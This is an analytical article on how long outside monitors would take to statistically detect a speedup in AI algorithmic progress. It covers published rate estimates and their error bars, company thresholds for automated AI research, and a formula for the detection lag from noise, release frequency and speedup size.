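# How long it would take to detect a speedup in AI algorithmic progress

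## What counts as a speedup, and what it means to detect one

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms, training data and training methods all contribute to it. Together with growth in computing power, it accounts for much of the improvement in AI models.

AI companies now hand a large part of their research to AI models. If that makes the research go faster, algorithmic progress should speed up. Company staff can watch for this in their own experiments. An outside monitor (a government body, researcher or auditor who relies on what the companies publish or report) mostly sees model releases. The first results of a real speedup look much like a couple of unusually good models, so it takes time for anyone outside to tell the difference.

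### Compute, doubling times and rates

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains algorithmic progress with a chart of ability against training compute. When one model design is trained several times with increasing compute, the points form a rising line. An innovation, such as a better way of filtering the training data, shifts the line to the left because each level of ability takes less compute. If a model needs half as much compute to reach the same level after the innovation, the gain is a factor of two. Researchers multiply the actual compute by this gain to get "effective compute". Training with 10^25 operations then produces a model as good as 2 × 10^25 operations would have produced before the innovation.

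The doubling time is the time in which algorithmic progress halves the training compute needed for a fixed ability. If the doubling time is *d* months, the compute needed halves 12/*d* times a year, so it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. If *d* is 8.4 months, for example, it halves 1.43 times a year and falls by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. In powers of ten, that is 0.43 a year, since 10^0.43 is also about 2.7. This last number is the rate of progress. It is the most convenient of the three because steady exponential progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the rate is its slope.

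A speedup is a rise in that slope, and the speedup factor is the new slope divided by the old one. If the rate doubles, the doubling time drops from 8.4 months to 4.2, and the yearly factor squares, from 2.7 to about 7.2. Claims that progress is "twice as fast" are easy to misread as meaning that the yearly factor doubles.

| Speedup factor | Doubling time | Rate (powers of ten a year) | Yearly fall in compute needed |
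|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 8.4 months | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| 1.2 | 7.0 months | 0.52 | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 0.86 | 7.2 times |
| 3 | 2.8 months | 1.29 | 20 times |
| 5 | 1.7 months | 2.15 | 140 times |

A single large discovery can halve the compute needed within a month, but it is not a speedup in this sense if progress then returns to its old pace. On the chart, it appears as a step with the same slope before and after. A monitor who sees only the first few models after the step cannot easily tell it from a change of slope.

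The chart also assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so that the old and new lines run parallel. Epoch AI doubts this, because some innovations seem to save a far larger proportion in large training runs than in small ones. If so, part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from companies using ideas they already had in larger training runs, where those ideas save more. The measured rate could then rise because spending on compute rose, even if researchers were finding new ideas no faster than before.

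### The two series that monitors watch

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a fixed level of ability, usually a score on some benchmark, and track how the training compute needed to reach it falls over the years. The rate of that fall is the rate of algorithmic progress. This method measures the right thing, but it needs training compute figures that companies often don't publish, and each trend may be based on only a handful of models. That is one reason published estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

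The alternative is to plot how capable each new model is against its release date. Two scales are in common use:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Benchmarks that several models have taken link the rest, so two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests.
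- The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then runs the models on the same tasks. A curve fitted to each model's successes and failures gives the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

Capability scores can be measured with access to the models and no secret data, but they don't separate the effects of compute and algorithms. A bend in the ECI might mean that research has sped up or that a company has opened a very large data centre. To isolate algorithmic progress, a monitor has to subtract the effect of growth in training compute, which still requires the compute figures.

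### Detection as a test

In any series a monitor uses, individual models scatter around the trend line, partly because of noise in the benchmarks and partly because of real differences between companies. To detect a speedup, the monitor therefore has to choose a rule in advance, such as raising an alarm if the new points lie a certain distance above the old line, and accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong. Three numbers describe how well the rule works. The false alarm rate is how often it triggers an alarm when there is no speedup. Its power is the probability that it triggers an alarm when there is a speedup of a given size. The detection lag is the time between the start of a real speedup and the alarm.

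A made-up example shows how these trade off against each other. Suppose a monitor knows the old trend exactly, at 0.43 powers of ten a year, and judges each new model on its own. Models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten, a factor of two in effective compute. The monitor raises the alarm when a model lands so far above the old trend that only 5% of models would land there by chance, so the false alarm rate is 5% per model. If the scatter is normally distributed, the threshold is 0.49 powers of ten above the trend.

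Suppose the rate of progress now doubles. The true trend then rises above the old line by 0.43 powers of ten a year, so it reaches the bar after about 14 months. Even then, half of all new models fall below the bar. For any one model to have an 80% chance of setting off the alarm, the gap has to grow to 0.75, which takes 21 months. A more cautious monitor, who accepts only a 1% false-alarm rate and wants 95% power, would need 33 months to detect the same speedup.

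The size of the speedup matters even more. With the 5% and the 80% unchanged, a fivefold speedup takes about 5 months to detect, while a 20% speedup takes more than eight and a half years. None of these figures is a forecast, because a better test would pool the evidence from several models, and a realistic one would also have to estimate the old trend. We can't say how long detection would take without first specifying the size of the speedup and the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed speedups.

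Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. A monitor who looks at one new model a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one within a year, if the errors are independent. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without the period it covers. Lowering the yearly rate means requiring stronger evidence at each check, which lengthens the lag before a speedup is detected.

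### Which sizes matter

The AI companies have themselves named some speedups that they would treat as dangerous. The most explicit definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed at the start of December. Its threshold for automated research covers models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost. It also covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic sets two conditions:

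- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant contributions from AI to the research.
- It is plausible that automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

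Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", so if compute growth stays the same, algorithmic progress has to more than double to meet it. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute grows 3-fold and algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold, for a 9-fold gain in effective compute. Doubling that rate means a gain of 9 squared, or 81-fold, in a year. If compute still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is 3 cubed, so the rate of algorithmic progress has to triple. In general, if algorithms supply a share *s* of the total rate, doubling the total through algorithms alone takes a speedup factor of 1 + 1/*s*, which is 2.5 if they supply two thirds and 4 if they supply one third. A doubling of the algorithmic trend is therefore a smaller change than Anthropic's threshold requires, and it takes longer to detect.

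Anthropic has twice revised the definition to clarify what it measures. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers of an earlier version could take the doubling to mean researchers' productivity, when the company meant the pace of capabilities. Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily produce twice the progress. In July, the company said that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress far faster than it would otherwise be but other factors kept the overall rate flat. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision helps outside monitors because it requires the visible trend to bend, although a trend line alone cannot show that AI caused the bend. Anthropic can also act before a bend appears if it expects one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company declared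 the threshold met in November on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher bar. Either of two indicators can trigger its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a research agent of superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The speedup factor is therefore 5, but "generational improvement" is a looser unit than anything on the ECI, and two observers could disagree about whether a given release qualifies. The framework defines a lower level, "High", as the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer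 as an assistant, which doesn't specify a rate of progress.

The 2025 wording may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But in September OpenAI was still applying the existing Critical definition for cybersecurity to its Astra model.

Google DeepMind's framework is harder to compare directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress, which it considers to cover all three companies' language on automated research. This suggests that Google's threshold is similar in kind, but it doesn't provide a third speedup size to test for. The sizes worth testing for are therefore a doubling and a quintupling of the rate of overall progress, plus the roughly 2.5-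 to 4-fold algorithmic speedup needed for a doubling if compute growth stayed the same.

False alarms matter as well as missed speedups, because crossing these thresholds has consequences. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic commits to an external review of its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. But a strict standard of proof can delay detection. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of OpenAI's Critical indicators are triggered too late. If "several months" in the lagging indicator means three, the company will have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time the condition is met.

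### Why delay is costly

Detecting a speedup late does not undo the progress made in the meantime, because the models and the knowledge of how to train them already exist. A speedup factor of *f* that goes undetected for a time *L* adds (*f* − 1) × *L* of extra progress, measured at the old pace. In the made-up example above, a doubling goes undetected for 21 months and adds 21 months of extra progress. A fivefold speedup is detected after about 5 months but adds the same amount. If AI is speeding up AI research, the factor may also grow while the evidence comes in, because each better model can help build the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case in which AI has taken over all of the research, returns to research effort stay at the levels in recent central estimates, and nothing else slows progress.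 The pace of progress then rises tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and shortages of compute or data, or tasks that are hard to automate, could slow or stop this. But in their scenario, a test with a lag of eighteen months would first detect the speedup when progress was already ten times as fast as before, and governments would only then start on safeguards that Chan and colleagues argue they need to prepare in advance.

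## Published estimates of the rate, and why their error bars are wide

Any test for a speedup needs an old rate of progress to compare with the new one. Published estimates of that rate come mostly from regressions. A researcher collects models with a known release date, training compute and test score, then fits an equation that divides the improvement in scores between growth in compute and the passage of time. The part attributed to time counts as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. In both cases, any error in measuring the inputs, or in estimating how much they contribute, becomes an error in the result.

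### The regression estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to 124 image classification models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. In their equation, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow with the calendar year as well as with the compute and data that developers used. They found a doubling time of about 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25 months. This equals 0.40 powers of ten a year, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.02. They assumed a constant pace because they had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warned against taking the result as evidence that the pace had been constant.

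Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models. They gathered more than 400 models and could use 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of ability was how well a model predicts the next piece of text in three standard collections. They started from a scaling law, an equation for how the prediction error *L* falls as the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D* grow:

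*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then replaced *N* with *N* × e^(*gt*) and *D* with *D* × e^(*ht*), where *t* is the publication date in years. A later model therefore behaves like a larger model trained on more data. Since training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h* and doubles every ln 2/(*g* + *h*) years.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. When they pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the median fell only slightly, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6. These estimates cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out gains from later stages such as training a model to reason.

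A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with the capability score that underlies the ECI. On their scale, which uses different units from the published index, frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their equation is simpler:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability and *F* its training compute. The slope *k* is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and *b* is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

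To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms and data. They had enough data for three: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed fell about 6-fold a year. The estimate varies by family, from 4-fold using Llama 2's *k* of 0.20 to 20-fold using Llama 3.1's *k* of 0.12. Including the statistical error in each family widens the range to between 1-fold, which means no progress, and 50-fold. They were puzzled by the low *k* for Llama 3.1 and trusted it less than the others, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

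### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean two things. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the ability of the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a level of ability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the level is reachable and can train small models on the output of the leader's larger model. It is also easier to observe, because measuring frontier progress properly requires knowing how an old training recipe would perform with today's compute, and usually nobody has tried it.

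In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. He used models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. The mean, weighted by his judgement of which levels were most reliable, was close to 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he expected about a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

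One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both have a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so a trend line that starts at either one can make an ordinary successor look like a large improvement. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also objected that the slopes range from about 2-fold a year at one score level to 30,000-fold at another, which is harder to answer. An estimate that depends so much on the choice of score level can support "faster than 3-fold" but not much more.

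Frontier progress is more useful than catch-up progress for detecting a speedup in AI research. Catch-up could accelerate because the leading models had become more useful for training other models, even if researchers were finding new ideas at the same pace.

### Estimates from 2026

This year's work has mostly reassessed the older numbers. In his February review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, an author of both language-model papers, gave a best guess of 10-fold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He also reported that the 2024 estimate, recalculated on updated data, has an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, wider than the 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold implied by the original doubling times. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, has included no newer estimate of the overall rate since.

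The most recent synthesis, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates into a central rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. This isn't quite the same quantity as the fall in training compute, because it is based mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given score. The rate is one of six inputs to the paper's calculation of whether AI research could become self-accelerating. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, compared with 24% for knowing the other five together.

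| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Rate (powers of ten a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) | 0.40 (0.14 to 1.02) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, pre-training | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 0.77 (0 to 1.7) |
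| MIRI | Catch-up, overall judgement | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute to run models | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.88) |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95% confidence intervals and others are 80% ranges based on personal judgement. Policy documents tend to cite whichever estimates are readily available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year based on a single 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold.

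### Where the width comes from

Compute and calendar date rise together, which makes their effects on scores hard to separate. If every developer used exactly 4.5 times as much compute each year, no regression could separate them. Real models vary more than that, but Ho and colleagues (2024) still cite this overlap as a reason for their wide interval. The overlap can also change the estimate a lot, as the 2025 data show. When Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated *k* from all models at once, the fit attributed some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, and algorithmic progress at the frontier came out at only 2.7-fold a year. An ordinary regression on both compute and date gave 20-fold a year.

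The quality of a developer's algorithms also affects how much compute and data it chooses to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this biases the 2024 regression, which assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates progress. It overstates progress if good algorithms let developers get by with less data. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

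Nobody knows whether the correlation is positive or negative in practice. Whitfill's only evidence is a difference between estimates of β, the exponent in the scaling law, which is about 0.37 in controlled training experiments and about 0.04 in the 2024 regression. Because the estimated rate has β in its denominator, the regression could be overstating progress about ninefold. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

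The estimates are also uncertain because few compute figures are published. Researchers rely on open models and outside estimates, and a single odd pair of models can completely distort a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) point out that if this were treated as a month of algorithmic progress, the annual rate would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Estimates also depend on the ability level chosen. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than one month. Early designs could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of compute, so nearly all the progress at that level is attributed to algorithms.

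The largest source of uncertainty in the 2025 estimate is *k*. If capability rises by Δ*C* a year, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(Δ*C*/*k*), and dividing that by the growth in actual compute gives the part due to algorithms. If Δ*C* is 0.55 and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is about what the paper's averages imply, then a *k* of 0.20 means that effective compute grows 16-fold a year and algorithms account for 3.5-fold. With a *k* of 0.12, effective compute grows 98-fold and algorithms account for 22-fold. Researchers had only twelve Llama models to help them choose between these two values of *k*.

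Lastly, it isn't always clear which compute to count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the language model BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute. Synthetic data, which one model generates for another to train on, causes the same problem. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried to leave out distilled models, but companies often don't disclose which models are distilled. Including them changed the central estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold, so for frontier progress this was a smaller problem than *k*. It probably matters more for catch-up estimates, where a distilled model can easily set the record for the least compute.

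### What the intervals seem to imply for detection

Taken at face value, error bars this wide imply that nobody could detect a speedup for decades. The 95% interval of Ho and colleagues (2024) runs from 0.25 to 0.80 powers of ten a year. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so one standard error is roughly 0.14, though the interval is lopsided. If a monitor measured the rate in two separate periods with that precision, the errors would combine, and the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of 0.14 × √2, or 0.20.

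If the rate doubled between the two periods, the difference would be 0.43, or about 2.2 standard errors. A test looking only for increases, with a 5% false alarm rate, would detect that about 70% of the time. Each period would need as much data as the original estimate, which took more than a decade to accumulate. Data for the second period could only be collected after the speedup started, so the detection lag would be over ten years.

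Smaller speedups are harder to detect. If progress became 1.5 times as fast, the doubling time would drop from 8.4 months to 5.6, which is inside the published interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The difference between the two periods would be about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be noise. Even a fourfold speedup would leave the doubling time inside the wider interval that Epoch AI reported for the updated data.

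Ho and colleagues tried a version of this comparison by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, using each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress looked faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that the data gave no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and that their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one. In another check, they kept only the models that don't use the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That left about half of the dataset, and the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, too wide to establish that algorithms had improved.

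### Why a change is easier to measure than a level

The two-period argument is too pessimistic because it treats all of the uncertainty about the rate as uncertainty about a change in the rate. A bathroom scale that reads 10% too high still shows correctly that somebody has gained 5%. Much of the uncertainty in the published estimates is likewise about errors that would affect both periods by the same proportion.

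In the 2025 equation, the rate of algorithmic progress is Δ*b*/*k*. If *b* rises by Δ*b*₁ per year before a breakpoint and by Δ*b*₂ per year after it, the speedup factor is (Δ*b*₂/*k*) ÷ (Δ*b*₁/*k*), which equals Δ*b*₂/Δ*b*₁ as long as *k* is the same in both periods.

The cancellation is not perfect, because *k* also goes into the calculation of *b*, which is the capability left over after subtracting *k* ln *F*. But the remaining error is small. Suppose again that capability rises by 0.55 units a year while compute grows 4.5-fold, and that the true *k* is 0.168. Then the rate of algorithmic progress doubles while compute keeps growing as before, which raises the yearly gain in capability to about 0.85. A monitor who used the wrong *k* would get the following results:

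| *k* the monitor uses | Rate before (powers of ten a year) | Rate after | Estimated speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 1.34 | 2.41 | 1.8 |
| 0.168 (average, correct here) | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.54 | 1.19 | 2.2 |

The monitor could be wrong about the old rate by a large margin and still estimate the speedup at between 1.8 and 2.2. For the total rate of progress, including compute growth, the formula is Δ*C*/*k*, so *k* cancels exactly and the speedup factor is the ratio of the two capability slopes. This is convenient for a threshold like Anthropic's, which concerns the overall pace. The monitor's precision then depends on the number of models and how widely they scatter around the trend.

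The cancellation fails if *k* changes between the periods, which would happen if new innovations saved more in larger training runs, as retraining experiments suggest some do. Ho and colleagues (2025) did not have enough data to test for this. A monitor who instead re-estimated *k* for each period, using Llama 2 for the first and Llama 3.1 for the second, would see estimated progress rise from 4-fold to 20-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale that is a speedup factor of 2.2, and all of it could come from the choice of model family.

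If *k* is wrong, a change in the growth rate of compute also looks like a change in the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithmic progress stays steady while the growth rate of compute doubles, from 4.5-fold a year to about 20-fold. In the example above, a monitor who used 0.12 for *k* would attribute some of the extra capability to algorithms and report a speedup of about 20%. A monitor who used 0.20 would report a slowdown of about 20% from the same data.

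Errors in the compute figures cancel only if they stay the same over time. If outsiders always underestimate training compute by half, every value of *b* shifts by the same amount and the slope is unaffected. But if developers go from using almost no compute on synthetic data to using as much on it as on the final training run over one year, and outsiders count only the final run, the recorded compute will be half the true figure by the end of the year. The estimate will then include 0.30 powers of ten of progress that never happened, about 70% of a normal year's progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Whitfill's selection bias has a similar effect. It distorts both periods in the same direction while developers' habits stay the same, but a change in how they match compute to algorithm quality could look like a change in the rate of progress.

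## Calculating the detection lag from noise, data frequency and the size of the speedup

A monitor can measure a change of slope more precisely when more models come out after the breakpoint and when they scatter less around the trend. A short formula gives the detection lag from the number of models, their scatter and the size of the speedup. It assumes the monitor knows more than any real one does, so it underestimates the lag, but most of the corrections are also easy to calculate.

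### Deriving the formula

Suppose the monitor knows the old trend exactly and knows the date on which a speedup would have started. If the slope rises by δ on that date, a model released *t* years later will be δ*t* above the old trend line on average, with noise of standard deviation σ.

Each model therefore gives its own estimate of δ, which is its height above the old line divided by *t*. Early models give terrible estimates. One month after the breakpoint, dividing by *t* multiplies the noise by twelve, while after a year it leaves the noise unchanged. The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each one by *t*², and the variance of the result is σ² divided by the sum of *t*² over all the models. With *r* models a year, spread evenly over *T* years, that sum is about *rT*³/3. So:

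variance of the estimated change = 3σ²/(*rT*³)

The variance falls with the cube of the waiting time, *T*. A longer wait brings more models, which accounts for one power of *T*, and the later models are further from the old line, which accounts for the other two.

The test reports a speedup if the estimated change is more than z_α standard errors above zero. For a 5% false alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. If the true change were exactly at that threshold, the test would catch it only half the time. For 80% power, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, and this second number is z_β. The lag is therefore the time at which δ equals z_α + z_β standard errors, or about 2.5. Solving for *T* gives:

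*T* = [3σ²(z_α + z_β)²/(*r*δ²)]^(1/3)

In the made-up example, a monitor who judges each model on its own takes 21 months to detect a doubling with 80% power. Pooling the models with this formula shortens that to 15 months if five models come out each year, and to 11 months if twelve do.

The formula also assumes that the trend changes slope without a jump. A monitor who can't rule out a one-off jump at the breakpoint has to estimate its size as well as the new slope, and the first few models mostly provide information about the jump. The 3 in the formula then becomes 12, which makes the lag 1.6 times as long (the cube root of 4). The longer lag is safer to plan with. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A monitor who ignored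 the jump would have counted part of it as a change in slope.

Atmospheric scientists have used the same relationship for decades to plan how long to run a measuring station. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives the years of monthly data needed to detect a trend of ω a year as (3.3σ/ω)^(2/3) when the noise is independent from month to month. This follows from the version with 12 in it, because the 12 and the *r* cancel when there are twelve readings a year. The 3.3 is z_α + z_β under the paper's stricter standard of two standard errors and 90% power.

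### What shortens the lag most

The lag depends on the noise, the number of models and the size of the speedup, but not equally. Halving the noise cuts the lag by 37%, while doubling the number of models cuts it by only 21%. Halving the lag by adding models alone would require eight times as many.

The speedup factor *f* affects the lag through δ, which is (*f* − 1) times the old rate. Raising *f* from 1.3 to 2 therefore multiplies δ by 3.3 and cuts the lag by more than half.

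Stricter statistical standards add fairly little to the detection lag. A monitor who wants a 1% false alarm rate and 95% power waits 37% longer than one who accepts a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. A monitor who judges one model at a time waits 60% longer after the same change.

### Lags for the two series

The next table gives lags calculated from the formula with round inputs, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. No published study reports these lags. The inputs for the ECI are progress of 14 points a year before the speedup, noise of 2.5 points and eight models a year. The inputs for the compute needed to reach a fixed ability are a 3-fold fall each year (0.48 powers of ten) before the speedup, noise of 0.5 powers of ten and five models a year.

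| Speedup factor | ECI, months | ECI if a jump is possible | Compute at fixed ability, months | Compute if a jump is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 11 | 18 | 43 | 68 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 19 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The ECI columns of the table show the lag in detecting a speedup in overall progress, including progress from more compute. The other two columns are for algorithmic progress alone, where the lag is nearly four times as long. The noise in that series is about as large as a year of progress, compared with about two months of progress on the ECI.

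The shortest lags are less precise than they look, because at eight models a year, one comes out only every six weeks. If the first comes out six weeks after a twofold speedup begins, the test reaches 80% power with the third, after four and a half months. A fivefold speedup needs only one model, so the lag is the time until the next release.

### Checking the inputs against published data

The September 2026 version of Epoch AI's published ECI scores includes thirteen models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, or 7.5 a year. Their distances from the trend line have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, about half the 2.5 in the table. The earlier series of non-reasoning models has ten records in two years, or five a year, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points.

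So 2.5 is cautious, but some caution is warranted because the scores are themselves estimates, and the 90% intervals for recent models are about six points wide. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty when it predicts the next record model's score. At the end of its fitted data, the 90% interval for that prediction is eight points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4.

For a doubling of overall progress, the lag varies with these inputs as follows, with the lag for a possible jump in brackets:

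| Noise (ECI points) | Five models a year | Eight models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 months (6) | 3 months (5) |
| 2.0 | 5 months (8) | 4 months (7) |
| 2.5 | 6 months (9) | 5 months (8) |
| 4.0 | 8 months (13) | 7 months (11) |

The inputs for the compute series are harder to check because its noise has two sources, one of which is error in the compute figures. In the data behind an earlier trend analysis, Epoch AI put GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, which implies a standard deviation of 0.22 powers of ten. For GPT-5, the interval is 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.30 powers of ten if it is also a 90% interval.

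The other source is scatter in ability. With the slope *k* of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues (2025) used, ten times the compute is worth about 9 ECI points, so noise of 2.5 points is equivalent to 0.27 powers of ten. Adding the larger compute error brings the total to 0.40, or almost 0.5 with the lower *k* from the Llama 3.1 models. If 0.4 is right, a doubling takes 17 months to detect instead of 19.

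The assumption of five usable models a year may be too high. To cross-check their main estimate, Ho and colleagues searched within narrow bands of ability for later models that used less compute. They found only 6 to 12 models per band, in data that start in 2023, and the compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, depending on the band. If only three usable models come out each year, the lag for detecting a doubling rises to 23 months, or 36 months if a jump is possible.

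The rate of progress before the speedup affects the lag more than either. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability was falling 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a doubling of the rate of progress is a much bigger change in absolute terms and takes 12 months to detect with the same noise. If it was falling 2.5-fold a year, as in the lowest published estimates, a doubling takes 22 months to detect.

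### Growth in compute hides speedups and imitates them

The ECI's five-month lag is for a doubling of overall progress. If only algorithmic progress doubles, the trend bends less. In the 2025 estimates, capability grows each year by *k* times the growth in the logarithm of compute, plus an algorithmic term:

0.168 × ln 4.5 + 0.297 ≈ 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55

Doubling the algorithmic term raises the total from 0.55 to 0.85, which is only a 1.5-fold speedup. This adds about 7.6 points a year to the ECI slope, compared with 14 if the total doubled, so the lag grows from 5 months to 7.6, or from 8 months to 12 if a jump is possible. These figures depend on *k*, which is uncertain. If *k* is 0.12, algorithms account for two thirds of the total and the lag is 6.6 months. If *k* is 0.20, they account for less than half and the lag is 8.5 months.

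Faster growth in training compute can also speed up the capability trend by itself. If algorithmic progress continued at the same rate but training compute grew 20-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, capability would grow by 0.80 a year. That is 1.5 times as fast as before, and on the ECI it would look almost the same as a doubling of algorithmic progress. If compute grew 10-fold a year, the speedup would be about 1.2-fold.

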